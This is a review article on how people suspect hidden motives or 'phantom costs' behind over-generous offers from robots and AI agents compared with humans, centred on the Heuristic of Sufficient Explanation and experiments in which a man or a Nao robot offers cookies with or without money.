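# How People Attribute Hidden Intentions to Robots and AI Agents in Economic Exchanges, Compared with Humans

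## What it means to see a hidden intention behind an offer

A hidden intention, or ulterior motive, is an aim that the recipient of an offer thinks the other party is concealing. People look for such aims in salespeople, strangers and negotiating partners. They now also deal with artificial agents: robots, chatbots, computer players and other AI systems that make or answer offers. Researchers in psychology and human-robot interaction have begun to ask whether people suspect these agents as they suspect humans, and whether the suspicion changes what they accept. This research is about what people believe about machines, which is a separate question from whether machines have intentions. On the second question, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, possess the intentionality people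 attribute to them.

*Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) compared how people responded when a stranger or a small humanoid robot offered them a cookie, with or without two dollars for eating it. The money made people less willing to accept, whether the offer came from the human or the robot.

Someone who hesitates to take the robot's cookie could be thinking any of three things. She may think the robot has an intention, meaning that it is offering the cookie to achieve something. She may think the intention is bad or concealed, and that the robot wants her to eat the cookie for a reason it isn't revealing. Or she may think the cookie is a risk regardless of anyone's intentions, because it could be stale.

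People can make one of these judgments without making the others. A waiter who recommends the fish intends you to order it and hides nothing. Friends planning a surprise party hide a kind aim. A dented tin of beans may be dangerous although nobody intended any harm. Studies of generous offers tend to combine these judgments, partly because researchers use one name, phantom costs, for both inferred bad motives and inferred risks. In *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) used separate statements for a scenario about a parking spot. Participants rated whether the agent had good intentions and whether it had "hidden reasons for making this offer". They also rated whether something might be wrong with parking there and whether the spot seemed unsafe or unreliable. The researchers then averaged the answers into a single score because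 they were correlated. A high score could therefore come from someone who distrusts the robot or from someone who expects a problem with the parking spot.

### Why generosity needs a reason

Most offers raise no question about motive because the motive is obvious. A bakery sells cookies for money, and gives away samples in the hope that you will buy a bag. These offers fit people's expectation that others act at least partly from self-interest. The stranger's offer of a cookie and two dollars does not fit it, because he gives up both and gets nothing that the recipient can see.

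The recipient of an offer can treat it as evidence about the person making it, as well as a bundle of goods. On a simple economic view, only the goods matter, and the extra money should only help because two dollars and a cookie are worth more than a cookie. But if the person making the offer is as self-interested as most people, he must be getting something out of it, and if the recipient can't see what, it may come at her expense. She could also explain the offer by deciding that he is unusually kind, has lost a bet, or is running a psychology experiment. She is more likely to infer a hidden motive when he gives no reason of his own.

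This expectation is much less clear for a robot, which does not eat cookies and has no use for money. Lebrun and colleagues treated it as an open question whether people expect robots to pursue their own interest at all. If they don't, a robot's generosity violates no expectation and needs no explanation. If they carry over their habits from dealing with humans, a generous robot should look as suspicious as the stranger. They might also look past the robot to its principal, the person or firm it acts for, who presumably bought the cookies and wants something in return. Their suspicion would then be an ordinary suspicion about a human.

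### Explaining a machine by its aims or by its design

The usual vocabulary for these differences comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) considers how a player might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. No one could work out the move from the physics of the circuits. A player who knew the program could predict the move by following the computation. This is the design stance, which explains a thing's behaviour by what its makers built or programmed it to do. But the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the rules and the goal of winning.

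Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. You first decide to treat the thing as a rational agent. Then you work out what it ought to believe, and after that what it ought to want, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, you predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Taking the intentional stance does not by itself make people suspicious. The chess player assumes the computer has a plan to beat him, but nobody would call that an ulterior motive.

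Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch illustrate the design stance with a vending machine that hands out more snacks than the customer paid for. The customer concludes that it has malfunctioned, which explains the extra snacks without a motive. She might still check the date on the wrapper, because a faulty machine can be a risk without intending harm. People's stance toward the same machine can also change with what it offers. In the parking scenario, participants explained a robot's offer in terms of beliefs, desires or intentions more often when the robot added an unexplained ten dollars than when it only pointed out a free space.

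The design stance can also lead people to suspect a human motive. *Intentional or Designed?*, a 2024 study of how people react when generative AI fails them, describes the stance as a belief that the system runs on algorithms and on objectives its creators set in advance. Because those creators have interests, a customer who regards a sales chatbot as nothing but code can still suspect the firm that wrote the code. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of apologies from chatbots, most participants described chatbots in mechanistic terms, and about 31% said the humans behind chatbots control what they do. If people rate a machine as having little mind, that is therefore weak evidence that they trust its offers.

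People can talk about a machine's wishes without believing it has any. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compare this to watching a cartoon, where the viewer understands that Donald Duck is angry and wants his pancakes back but does not think he exists. Datteri (2025) notes that few studies of human-robot interaction set out to ask people whether they believe robots have minds. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a review from August 2026, users consistently ascribe beliefs and intentions to systems that they acknowledge lack them, most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they say. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a review from February 2026, instead suggests that a significant number of users may mean these attributions literally. The difference may matter less to someone receiving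 an offer than to a philosopher, since treating the robot as if it had a hidden intention could be enough to make her turn down the offer.

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed in 2007 that people perceive minds along two dimensions: agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to sense and feel. People tend to attribute a fair amount of agency to robots but much less experience. Concealing an aim takes planning, so people who attribute agency to a robot can suspect it of hiding one. Suspecting it of self-interest seems to require attributing experience too, because it is hard to see what something that can't enjoy or suffer anything would gain by cheating you.

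### Whether people describe robots and chatbots in mental terms

The best-known studies of robots predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and their results depend a good deal on the question asked. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke showed 90 university students captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, mopping the floor, baking a cake or breaking a glass. Ellis was a person for about half the students and a humanoid robot for the rest. The students rated the behaviour as almost equally intentional on a seven-point scale, 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. One caption, in which Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner, came close to describing a hidden intention. The students found a conscious goal almost as plausible a cause of the robot's lie (5.4) as of the person's (5.8), though they thought the robot had considerably less control over it. Because they read in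 the caption that Ellis was lying, the result cannot show that they would have suspected a lie themselves.

In work from 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle let people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words. According to Lebrun and colleagues' summary, people used similar explanations for robots and humans. Some of that similarity depends on how the explanations were classified. De Graaf and Malle counted references to a robot's programming as explanations of intentional behaviour, while Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch count them as mechanistic because they appeal to design.

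Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian participants 34 short photo stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot. For each story, participants moved a slider between a mechanical explanation (0) and a mental one (100). The average was 40.73, a mild lean towards the mechanical, but averages for single stories ranged from about 10 to about 78. Among the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 30% leaned towards mental explanations overall. The slider probably accounts for much of the difference between this result and that of the kitchen study, because Thellman and colleagues never asked their students to weigh an intention against a malfunction. When the iCub group later ran a version that also included a human, participants preferred mental descriptions for the human and mechanical ones for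 the robot.

Who is answering also matters, though it isn't clear how. Roselli, Navare and colleagues (2024) gave the iCub test to psychotherapists, who averaged 51.9, and to roboticists, who averaged 36.7. This gap may not be due to the roboticists' knowledge of how robots work, because there were only 14 therapists and 12 roboticists, and all the therapists were women while most of the roboticists were men. *The role of prior exposure* (Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023) also reports evidence against that explanation. People attributed more intentionality to robots after a lecture on how robots function, and those with a technical education attributed more than those with an artistic one.

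One experiment links this kind of attribution to an exchange. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf report showing 155 people a video in which a human tries to trick a Pepper robot by moving a ball while it looks away. About 19% explained the robot's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that the human was deceiving it. When dividing resources with the robot, these participants were also less willing to accept offers from it that they considered unfair. This is a correlation in a small subgroup, but it suggests that the beliefs people attribute to a robot can affect which offers they accept from it.

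Newer research on robots is consistent with the view that people see them as having agency but not much feeling. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), the human-like explanations that people expected from a robot mostly cited what it perceived, wanted or thought, and very few mentioned a feeling or a choice.

Much of the research has since moved to language models, which usually have no face or body and persuade by talking. *LLMorphism* (2026) plausibly suggests that language alone might lead people to see a mind in a model, because for most of history only humans produced fluent, responsive language and people learned to assume a mind behind it. Framing also has an effect, according to the title of *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

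Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities on a scale from 1 to 100. Capacities such as planning, deciding and reasoning averaged 59, and emotions such as fear, hope and pleasure averaged 12. A majority, 57%, allowed some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, although the median rating was 6. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often on a quiz about countries' populations, while those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience took it slightly less often. Knowing only that someone attributes a mind to a machine is therefore not enough to predict whether they will go along with it.

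The most direct test of whether people read intentions into an AI's words comes from Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*. They had 59 Mandarin speakers read short dialogues. In one, a speaker reports eating fried chicken all day and the other praises such a healthy diet. Half the readers believed the replies came from a person and half from an AI companion, though the words were identical. Readers took the mismatched reply as irony 842 times when they thought a human had written it and 634 times when they thought an AI had. They attributed it to a misunderstanding 177 times for the human and 455 times for the AI. In brain recordings, a late response that researchers associate with working out a non-literal meaning was also weaker for the AI.

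In this experiment, people were more likely to see something odd as an error rather than as intentional when it came from a machine, and they might well do the same with an oddly generous offer. But when readers did think the AI was being ironic, they called it sarcastic rather than humorous about as often as they did for a human, so there was no sign that they judged its intentions more kindly once they saw one. That comparison is based on an imprecise estimate, and irony, unlike a hidden motive, is meant to be noticed.

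Research on offers themselves covers social robots, from tabletop devices to near-perfect human replicas, as well as robot sales agents, computer players, shopping chatbots and language models. It draws on theories of suspicion, live encounters with a robot that gives too much, economic games played for money, consumer experiments and records from sales systems in use. It also includes scenario experiments, in which people read about a situation, often with a picture, and say what they would do.

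## Theories of when an offer arouses suspicion, and what they predict for machines

Most research on over-generous robots starts from a theory about over-generous people, the Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation, which Andrew Vonasch, Reyhane Mofradidoost and Kurt Gray published in 2024. According to the theory, people use a mental shortcut in which they check whether the known reasons for someone's behaviour are good enough to account for it. If they aren't, people assume that there are other reasons. When the behaviour is a generous offer, they often assume a phantom cost, which is an unmentioned bad motive or risk that may or may not be real.

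### Three conditions and five steps

In Lebrun and colleagues' summary of the model, people infer phantom costs when they expect the other party to act in his own interest, the offer is too generous to fit that expectation, and nothing explains the generosity well enough. All three conditions have to hold. A grandmother who gives her grandchildren twenty dollars doesn't meet the first, because people don't expect her to profit from them. A bakery's free samples don't meet the second, because they help it sell cookies. A neighbour who gives away a good sofa seems too generous, but his offer doesn't meet the third condition if he says he is moving abroad on Friday.

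To allay suspicion, an explanation has to be sufficient to account for the whole offer. *Overly good deals put us off* (Young, 2024) describes the original cookie experiment, in which a man on a university campus told strangers that he had been eating cookies with friends and had some left over. The leftovers explained why he would give away a cookie, but not why he would pay someone two dollars to eat it. Sufficiency differs from plausibility, which *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026) defines as how believable a reason is coming from a particular agent.

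People are reluctant to leave the puzzle unsolved, which Lebrun and colleagues connect with the need for closure, psychologists' term for the wish to settle an open question. A passer-by offered a cookie also has a practical reason to assume a bad explanation, because eating a poisoned cookie could do far more harm than refusing a good one. Vonasch has applied the same idea to conspiracy theories, which appeal to people when a large event seems to have too small a cause.

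The model divides the path from offer to decision into five steps:

1. Someone makes an offer that departs from what people normally do in that situation.
2. The recipient considers whether anything she knows explains it well enough.
3. If nothing does, she becomes suspicious and infers a hidden motive, a risk or both.
4. She weighs the benefits of the offer against its stated costs and its phantom costs. The balance is the offer's net psychological value.
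5. She accepts if the benefits outweigh the costs and refuses if they don't. Where the two are close, about half of people should accept.

### How money can make an offer worse

Net psychological value is a subtraction:

*V = B − C − P*

Here *B* is what the recipient thinks the offer is worth to her, *C* is its stated costs and *P* is its phantom costs. She can't be sure a phantom cost is real, so a simple way to estimate it is to multiply how bad the harm would be by how likely she thinks it is.

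In an invented example, a woman values a cookie at $1 and the stranger adds $2, so the benefits total $3, with no stated costs. She worries that someone has tampered with the cookie, and she would pay $100 to avoid the illness that might follow. If she puts the chance of illness at 5%, the phantom cost is $5 and the offer is worth -$2 to her, so she refuses. At 1%, the phantom cost is $1 and the offer is worth $2. She breaks even at 3%.

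The money itself adds $2 to the offer's value, whatever she believes about the cookie. But it can also make the offer worse by raising her estimate of the chance of illness. Suppose she would put that chance at 0.5% for a cookie offered without money, which makes the cookie worth 50 cents to her. Adding $2 makes the offer worth less to her if it raises her estimate by more than two percentage points. If her estimate jumps to 5%, she turns down a cookie she would have accepted without the money. When this happens to enough people, adding money to an offer lowers acceptance, which is the money backfire effect.

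If her estimate rises only to 1%, she is twice as suspicious but also more willing to accept. Suspicion and acceptance can therefore rise together, and people may infer phantom costs even in a study where more money doesn't lower acceptance. Because the model is compatible with both a rise and a fall in acceptance, it is hard to refute with acceptance rates alone, and researchers need a separate measure of what people suspect. The multiplication is also a simplification, since people tend to overweight small chances of disaster.

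### The evidence from offers between people

Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray tested the model in ten preregistered experiments with 4,205 participants in the United States and Iran. In the first, on the campus, 39.4% of people accepted a cookie on its own and 20.5% accepted one that came with $2, according to Lebrun and colleagues, though Young gives the second figure as 23%. In an online version with an imaginary cookie, the rates were higher, at 55.2% and 34.6%, but the money lowered acceptance by a similar amount, 19 percentage points on campus and 21 online. If the groups were otherwise alike, about one person in five would have taken the cookie alone but refused it with the money. Vonasch, writing for The Conversation in 2024, recalls that participants thought of poison, of someone spitting on the cookies, or of owing the man a favour.

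Young describes three online scenarios in which a stranger offered an ice cream sandwich, asked to come into the lobby of a building, or offered a lift home from the airport, sometimes adding an offer of money. Money reduced acceptance in all three. The lobby request differs slightly from the cookie offer because the stranger plainly wants to get in. But nothing explains why getting in is worth paying for, and participants doubted that his intentions were good.

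In one of three further experiments on wages, participants imagined that they were truck drivers looking at job advertisements that differed only in pay. They were willing to work for the normal $15 an hour. At $20 or $25, they expected more responsibility or harder work but thought the pay made up for it. At more than $900, most people rejected the job, and Vonasch recalls that they imagined driving for the mob, carrying radioactive waste or smuggling drugs. Across the wage studies, Young reports, people were slightly more likely to take a job when it paid up to about double the normal wage, but very high pay put them off. The subtraction predicts this pattern if phantom costs at first grow more slowly than the pay and later overtake it.

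Iranian participants considering a cleaning job showed the same pattern, but they became suspicious at wages that Americans would not find high. People seem to judge an offer against what they expect for that kind of exchange. It is less obvious when a robot has given too much, because hardly anyone knows how much robots normally give away, whereas most adults know roughly what a driver earns.

Wages below the normal rate also made people suspect a low-quality job. Low pay fits the expectation that employers act in their own interest, so people can infer unmentioned drawbacks from a price even when the model's conditions aren't met. Some of the phantom costs researchers record may reflect this more ordinary inference, which doesn't require a theory about anyone's motives.

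The experiment on flights gives the model its best support. Participants chose among three tickets, two of which cost $235 and $275. When the third cost $205, most people took it. When it cost $15, hardly anyone did, because they imagined terrorists and crashes. But when the researchers explained the $15 fare by saying that the seats were very uncomfortable, most people preferred it. Young puts the difference in interest at about tenfold. It is hard to see why uncomfortable seats would sell tickets unless they replaced a worse explanation in people's minds. If a traveller would pay $50 to avoid the seats, for example, the $15 ticket would still leave them $170 better off than the $235 one.

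Vonasch suggests that a "holiday sale" sign works the same way, by giving shoppers a reason for the discount. A benevolent reason can also be enough to explain a good offer, he says in the University of Canterbury's *Sweet deals raise suspicions, Canterbury-led study shows* (2024). The recipient matters too, as people who scored higher on a measure of general distrust inferred more phantom costs from an unusually good job offer.

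Most of these results come from people saying what they would do, sometimes in unlikely situations, such as a stranger paying them $100 to eat an ice cream sandwich. In Scientific American's *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem 'Too Good to Be True'*, the psychologist Rachel McCloy suggests that people may also refuse because they are reluctant to put themselves in someone's debt. Some participants in the cookie study mentioned owing a favour. If debt is the main reason, money from a robot should put people off less, because it is unclear what anyone could owe a robot.

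Another explanation, which doesn't involve motives, is that people will pay less for something when the transaction has unexplained features (*When Risk is Weird*, 2016). Being paid two dollars to eat a cookie is one such feature, and a robot standing in a corridor with a box of cookies is another. If weirdness deters people, they should be warier of the robot than of the man even when neither offers money. The flight result fits this explanation about as well as it fits phantom costs, since the uncomfortable seats also make the fare less weird. Participants' stated fears favour phantom costs, but people who have just refused something odd may invent a fear to justify refusing.

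### Four accounts of what changes when a machine makes the offer

Vonasch told Scientific American that people tend to treat AI agents as if they had minds, although they obviously don't. This is close to the computers-as-social-actors account, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed in the 1990s. They argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it and without believing that computers are people. In one of their experiments, people reviewed a computer more favourably when they gave the review on that computer than on a different one, much as they might spare a person's feelings. If being wary of generous strangers is one of these rules, people should apply it to robots too. They might like a robot more or less than a human overall, but an overly generous offer should increase their suspicion of both by the same amount.

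*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect less suspicion of robots. People often think robots have no personal goals and exist to serve. A human stranger who claims to be purely unselfish isn't very convincing, but a robot may not need to make the claim. This belief about robots could prevent suspicion in two ways. People might expect no self-interest from a robot, so its generosity would not surprise them. Or they might be surprised, remember that it is a robot, and accept that as the explanation. Both versions predict the same choices, but only the second predicts that people will mention the robot's helpfulness to explain a puzzling offer. In either case, they may still worry as much about the robot's cookie as about the man's, because a robot without self-interest can still be faulty.

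The same paper also describes how people might see a machine as a tool and suspect the person or company it acts for instead. A car dealership in Commack, New York, has used a robot called Promobot to help customers and collect their details, but the robot has to call a salesperson to make the sale. A customer who hears an absurdly low price from Promobot might suspect only the dealership. Lebrun and colleagues therefore expected people to suspect a manager more when he controls the seller than when the seller sets its own prices.

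The tool account also applies to human employees, since they follow orders too. A trainee who reads out a discount his manager set is in much the same position as Promobot. A fair comparison has to give the human and the machine the same freedom to decide. Otherwise, the effect of being a machine can't be separated from the effect of being a subordinate. In the corridor no manager is visible, so people would have to imagine one, such as an owner or a remote operator.

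Marketing researchers have an older account of suspicion, based on the buyer's experience of being sold things. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that people use this knowledge when they infer that a salesperson may have a motive to persuade them. In their experiments, when an ulterior motive came to mind easily, people used persuasion knowledge even when mentally busy. When it came to mind less easily, busy customers were less likely to use that knowledge, and they judged the salesperson more sincere than observers who were not busy did.

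Under the Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation, people become suspicious because they can't explain the offer, whereas under the persuasion knowledge model, they become suspicious because they think the seller is making it to get their money. A "Black Friday" sign could therefore reassure one shopper, who takes it as a reason for the discount, and put off another, who takes it as a trick. However, the four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* found that thinking about persuasion can also make people find a persuader more credible.

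If people recognise a tactic regardless of who uses it, they should resist the same pitch equally from a person and a chatbot, provided the motive is equally obvious, but a chatbot's motive may be less obvious. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) describes persuasion knowledge as consumers' literacy in common marketing tactics and their assumptions about what marketers want to achieve. People have had only a few years to acquire this literacy with chatbots, much less time than with car salesmen. A shopper absorbed in a conversation with a chatbot may also be like Campbell and Kirmani's busy customers.

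Recent findings on AI sellers don't fit the simple version very well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot only listed those products first. The chatbot was far more successful when instructed to persuade people actively, and its success fell only slightly, to 55.5%, when a "Sponsored" label was added and participants were warned that it would promote some products. Either the label didn't make people think about the motive while they were choosing, or they thought about it and were persuaded anyway. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a contrasting finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products that an AI recommends, relative to those that a human recommends. If that holds generally, people's reaction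 to a recognised motive depends on whether an AI or a human has it.

The table compares how the four accounts expect people to respond when a machine, instead of a human, makes the same over-generous offer.

| Account | Suspicion and acceptance, compared with a human's offer | Whom people suspect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers as social actors | Equal suspicion and an equal fall in acceptance | The machine | Extra generosity makes people clearly more suspicious of a human than of a machine |
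| Low self-interest | Less suspicion of motives and more acceptance, though people may still fear a fault | Often nobody | People expect no self-interest from the machine but suspect its motives as much as a human's |
| Machine as tool | Less suspicion of the machine, but similar suspicion and acceptance overall | The principal | People suspect the principal less when a machine replaces an equally controlled human |
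| Persuasion knowledge | Equal resistance if the sales motive is equally obvious | Whoever gains from the sale | People resist the same pitch much more from one than from the other, although the motive is equally obvious |

### Telling the accounts apart

Some results fit more than one account. If people say that a robot has fewer hidden reasons than a man, they may think that it has no interests, or they may suspect its owner instead. Researchers can't tell which from questions about the robot alone, so they also need to ask about the owner. People's choices also help to some extent. If people suspect nobody, they have no phantom cost to subtract from the offer's value, so more of them should accept. If they suspect the owner, they still subtract that cost and should refuse about as often as they would refuse the man.

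The social-actor and persuasion-knowledge accounts make similar predictions at a car dealership, where people have reason to be wary of any seller, but different ones when nobody is selling anything. If a robot gives away a cookie and two dollars, persuasion knowledge gives people little reason to suspect it, because this isn't a familiar sales tactic. The social-actor account still predicts suspicion, because people are used to being wary of generous strangers. The finding about general distrust suggests another test. If people carry their habits over from humans, those who distrust other people should be the ones who suspect robots, whereas if they see the robot as a tool, their opinion of the company behind it should matter more.

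In all of these tests, failing to find a difference between a human and a robot doesn't show that people suspect them equally, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. To support the social-actor account, researchers would have to decide beforehand the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

The other problem is when to ask people about self-interest. The Heuristic of Sufficient Explanation concerns what they expect before they hear the offer. Someone who has just decided that a salesman has a hidden motive will probably rate him as selfish, even if she had no opinion of him before the offer. If researchers ask only after the offer, perceived self-interest and suspicion will tend to be correlated whether or not expecting self-interest caused the suspicion.

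## Experiments in which a person or a robot offers a free cookie

Offering free cookies is a useful test of the social-actor and low self-interest accounts because neither the stranger nor the robot is selling anything. If the offer includes an unexplained two dollars, people should be equally wary of both under the social-actor account, but less wary of the robot under the low self-interest account. Lebrun and colleagues (2024) adapted the campus cookie experiment to compare a man with a robot, in photographs and in person.

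### How the man and the robot made the offer

The robot was a Nao, a blue humanoid 58 centimetres tall that is common in research because it is fully programmable. The man was in his twenties, casually dressed and smiling slightly. Each held a clear container of cookies, claimed to have been eating with friends, and invited people to have one of the leftovers. In half the cases, the man or robot also offered two dollars to anyone who ate one. Neither explained why they were offering money, as Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) note in *People reject free gifts from robots because they infer bad intentions*, a poster about the study.

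In the online part, 466 Americans with a median age of 36 imagined that they were out for a walk when a man or a robot started talking to them. They read the offer, saw a photograph of whoever was making it, and chose whether to eat the cookie. Then they explained their choice and rated several statements about the man or the robot.

The in-person part took place indoors at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The 224 participants were nearly all students, with a median age of 20, and they did not know they were in a study until they had taken or refused a real cookie. The researchers excluded another nine people who guessed that it was a study. Nao stood on a table at about head height, with a coin stuck to the back of its hand when the offer included money. It couldn't walk up to anyone, so it called out to people as they passed, and the man did the same to keep the comparison fair.

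An experimenter controlled Nao's words and gestures from a laptop, watching passers-by through the robot's cameras. He sat several metres away with his back to the robot, looking like a student at work. Researchers call this the Wizard-of-Oz method, and it lets them run the experiment without building a robot that can manage the conversation by itself. The experimenter knew the hypotheses, which could have influenced how he ran the robot, although he followed a detailed script to prevent this.

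In this study of hidden intentions, a person was secretly controlling the robot, so anyone who suspected this was right. Almost nobody on campus remarked that the robot wasn't autonomous.

### How many people took the cookie

The published results come from a logistic regression, which works in log odds. The odds of accepting are the number of people who accept for each one who refuses, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The model starts from the man on screen offering a cookie alone, where the log odds are -1.0647. To get from there to the robot on screen offering a cookie and two dollars, we add 1.1888 for the robot, -0.9406 for the money and 0.4040 for the combination of robot and money. The total is -0.4125, which converts to a probability as follows:

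*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^0.4125) = 1 / (1 + 1.51) = 0.40

So 40% of people accepted, or 47 out of 118. The same calculation gives the other rates.

| Who made the offer | Accepted the cookie alone | Accepted the cookie with $2 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, on screen | 26% | 12% | 14 |
| Robot, on screen | 53% | 40% | 13 |
| Man, in person | 65% | 24% | 41 |
| Robot, in person | 61% | 30% | 31 |

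Money made people less likely to accept in all four comparisons. The evidence is weakest for the robot on screen, where the result was only just statistically significant (p = .044).

Of the 31 people who took a cookie in person when the offer included two dollars, 12 left the coin. The researchers counted them as accepting because they had agreed to eat the cookie. Only about one person in six took both the cookie and the money.

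It is less clear whether the money put people off the robot less than the man, because the answer depends on how the fall in acceptance is measured. On screen, acceptance fell by about the same number of percentage points for both. But fewer people accepted the man's cookie without money, so this fall more than halved his acceptance rate and reduced the robot's by only a quarter. In the regression, which compares odds, the money cut the odds of acceptance by a factor of 2.56 for the man and 1.71 for the robot, so the effect was about 1.5 times as large for the man.

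This difference was not statistically significant (p = .362), but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the effects were equal. The 95% interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 0.6 to 3.6. At 0.6, the money would have harmed the robot's offer more than the man's, and at 3.6, it would have harmed the man's far more. In person, the factors were 5.81 for the man and 3.61 for the robot, which is again consistent with either account.

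An earlier online run gives slightly better evidence. Its final sample was 471 people from 27 countries, but Lebrun and colleagues reran the study with Americans because some participants seemed to have misunderstood the scenario or had answered in Spanish. In an appendix, they analyse both groups together. Acceptance fell from 25% to 15% for the man and from 50% to 38% for the robot. With roughly twice as many people, the estimated difference between man and robot shrank from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.2, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.2. This weakly suggests that the money had similar effects on both, but ruling out a moderate difference would take a much larger study.

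### What people suspected

Acceptance rates don't show what people were thinking, but the online participants also rated how far they agreed that the person or robot "had hidden reasons" for offering the cookie. On a scale from 1 to 7, the man scored 3.32 when he offered a cookie alone and 5.08 when he added money. The robot scored 2.84 and 3.97. Money made people more suspicious of both, but the increase was larger for the man, and this time the difference between the two increases was statistically significant (p = .020).

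The midpoint of the scale is 4, so people on average agreed that the man with the money had hidden reasons. They doubted that the robot had hidden reasons when there was no money, and were about neutral when there was. Money lowered ratings of good intentions more for the man, from 5.12 to 3.25, than for the robot, from 5.15 to 4.37.

These ratings fit the low self-interest account better than the social-actor account. However, participants gave them after deciding whether to eat the cookie and writing down why, so those who refused might have rated the offer as more suspicious to be consistent with their choice.

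When the man and the robot on screen offered a cookie without money, people were twice as likely to accept the robot's. Suspicion doesn't explain this gap, the most striking between the two, either, because people rated the robot's hidden reasons only half a point lower than the man's. Their written explanations suggest a simpler cause. When the man offered only a cookie, 59% of people said they didn't take food from strangers, compared with 21% when the robot did. Many people seem to have a rule about strangers that they don't apply to robots, and they can follow it without considering the other party's motives. People were also more often excited by the robot's offer (37%) than by the man's (16%).

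Two coders sorted the explanations from both parts of the study into categories. The suspicion category included people who thought that something was weird or that the cookie might be poisoned. Dividing the published counts by group size gives the share of people who mentioned a suspicion.

| Who made the offer | Mentioned suspicion, cookie alone | Mentioned suspicion, cookie with $2 |
|---|---|---|
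| Man, on screen | 30% | 69% |
| Robot, on screen | 19% | 43% |
| Man, in person | 7% | 41% |
| Robot, in person | 13% | 47% |

On screen, people were much more likely to voice suspicion of the man's offer than of the robot's. In person, a slightly larger share were suspicious of the robot's offer of money (28 of 60 people) than of the man's (22 of 54). Adding money in person raised suspicion by almost the same amount for both, 33 percentage points for the man and 34 for the robot. If these were the only results, they would support the social-actor account.

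The two sets of explanations are not quite comparable, though. Online participants typed their reasons anonymously, while people on campus gave theirs face to face, after learning that the offer was part of a psychology study. The experimenter asked for the reasons when the man had made the offer, and student volunteers asked when the robot had. People may have found it more awkward to tell a researcher that they thought his cookies were poisoned than to tell a volunteer that they distrusted a robot, which could have reduced the number who admitted suspecting the man.

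The money also made people less likely to give credit for generosity. When the man offered only a cookie, about a fifth of people mentioned something good about him, such as his kindness. When he added two dollars, none of 172 people did. Favourable comments about the robot fell from 21% to 6%. Paying someone would not normally make a man seem less kind, so people had probably stopped believing that he was acting out of kindness.

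Some people trusted Nao because it was a robot. "It is a robot. I don't think it would poison me," one participant wrote. Another doubted that a robot would "lie to me or have ill intentions". Some expected robots to be harmless, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to injure humans. These answers suggest that people considered whether Nao might have a bad motive and ruled it out because it was a robot. People still worried about the cookies themselves, and around 11% mentioned hygiene when the robot made the offer, compared with 6% when the man did.

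Other people noticed that robots don't eat and don't have friends. They concluded that someone else must have made the cookies, and they didn't trust that person. In terms of the earlier accounts, they treated Nao as a tool and suspected its principal. This suspicion could easily be missing from the ratings, because the statement about hidden reasons referred only to the robot. Part of the robot's advantage in the ratings may therefore come from people who suspected a human instead.

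### Who stopped for the robot

The in-person acceptance rates, which are similar for the man and the robot, leave out most of the people who noticed the robot. Volunteers counted 388 passers-by who noticed Nao, for example by looking at it or slowing down when it spoke, and then walked on, compared with 17 for the man. If these people are added to the final samples, about three in four of those who noticed the robot ignored it, compared with about one in seven for the man. If everyone who walked on is counted as refusing, the acceptance rate would be about one in ten for the robot, with or without money, and nearly four in ten for the man.

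Counting everyone who walked past the robot as a refusal would probably overstate how many people rejected the cookie. Lebrun and colleagues suggest that some may not have realised that the robot was talking to them, or may have felt uncomfortable or not known how to respond. Others may not have thought it rude to ignore a machine. But people who distrusted the robot would have walked on too. Some turned round, and others kept more than ten metres away. The 116 people who stopped long enough to hear the robot out may have been unusually curious or trusting, whereas the man's sample was closer to a cross-section of passers-by. People on their own mostly ignored the robot, so those who stopped were often in groups, and being with friends may have made them bolder.

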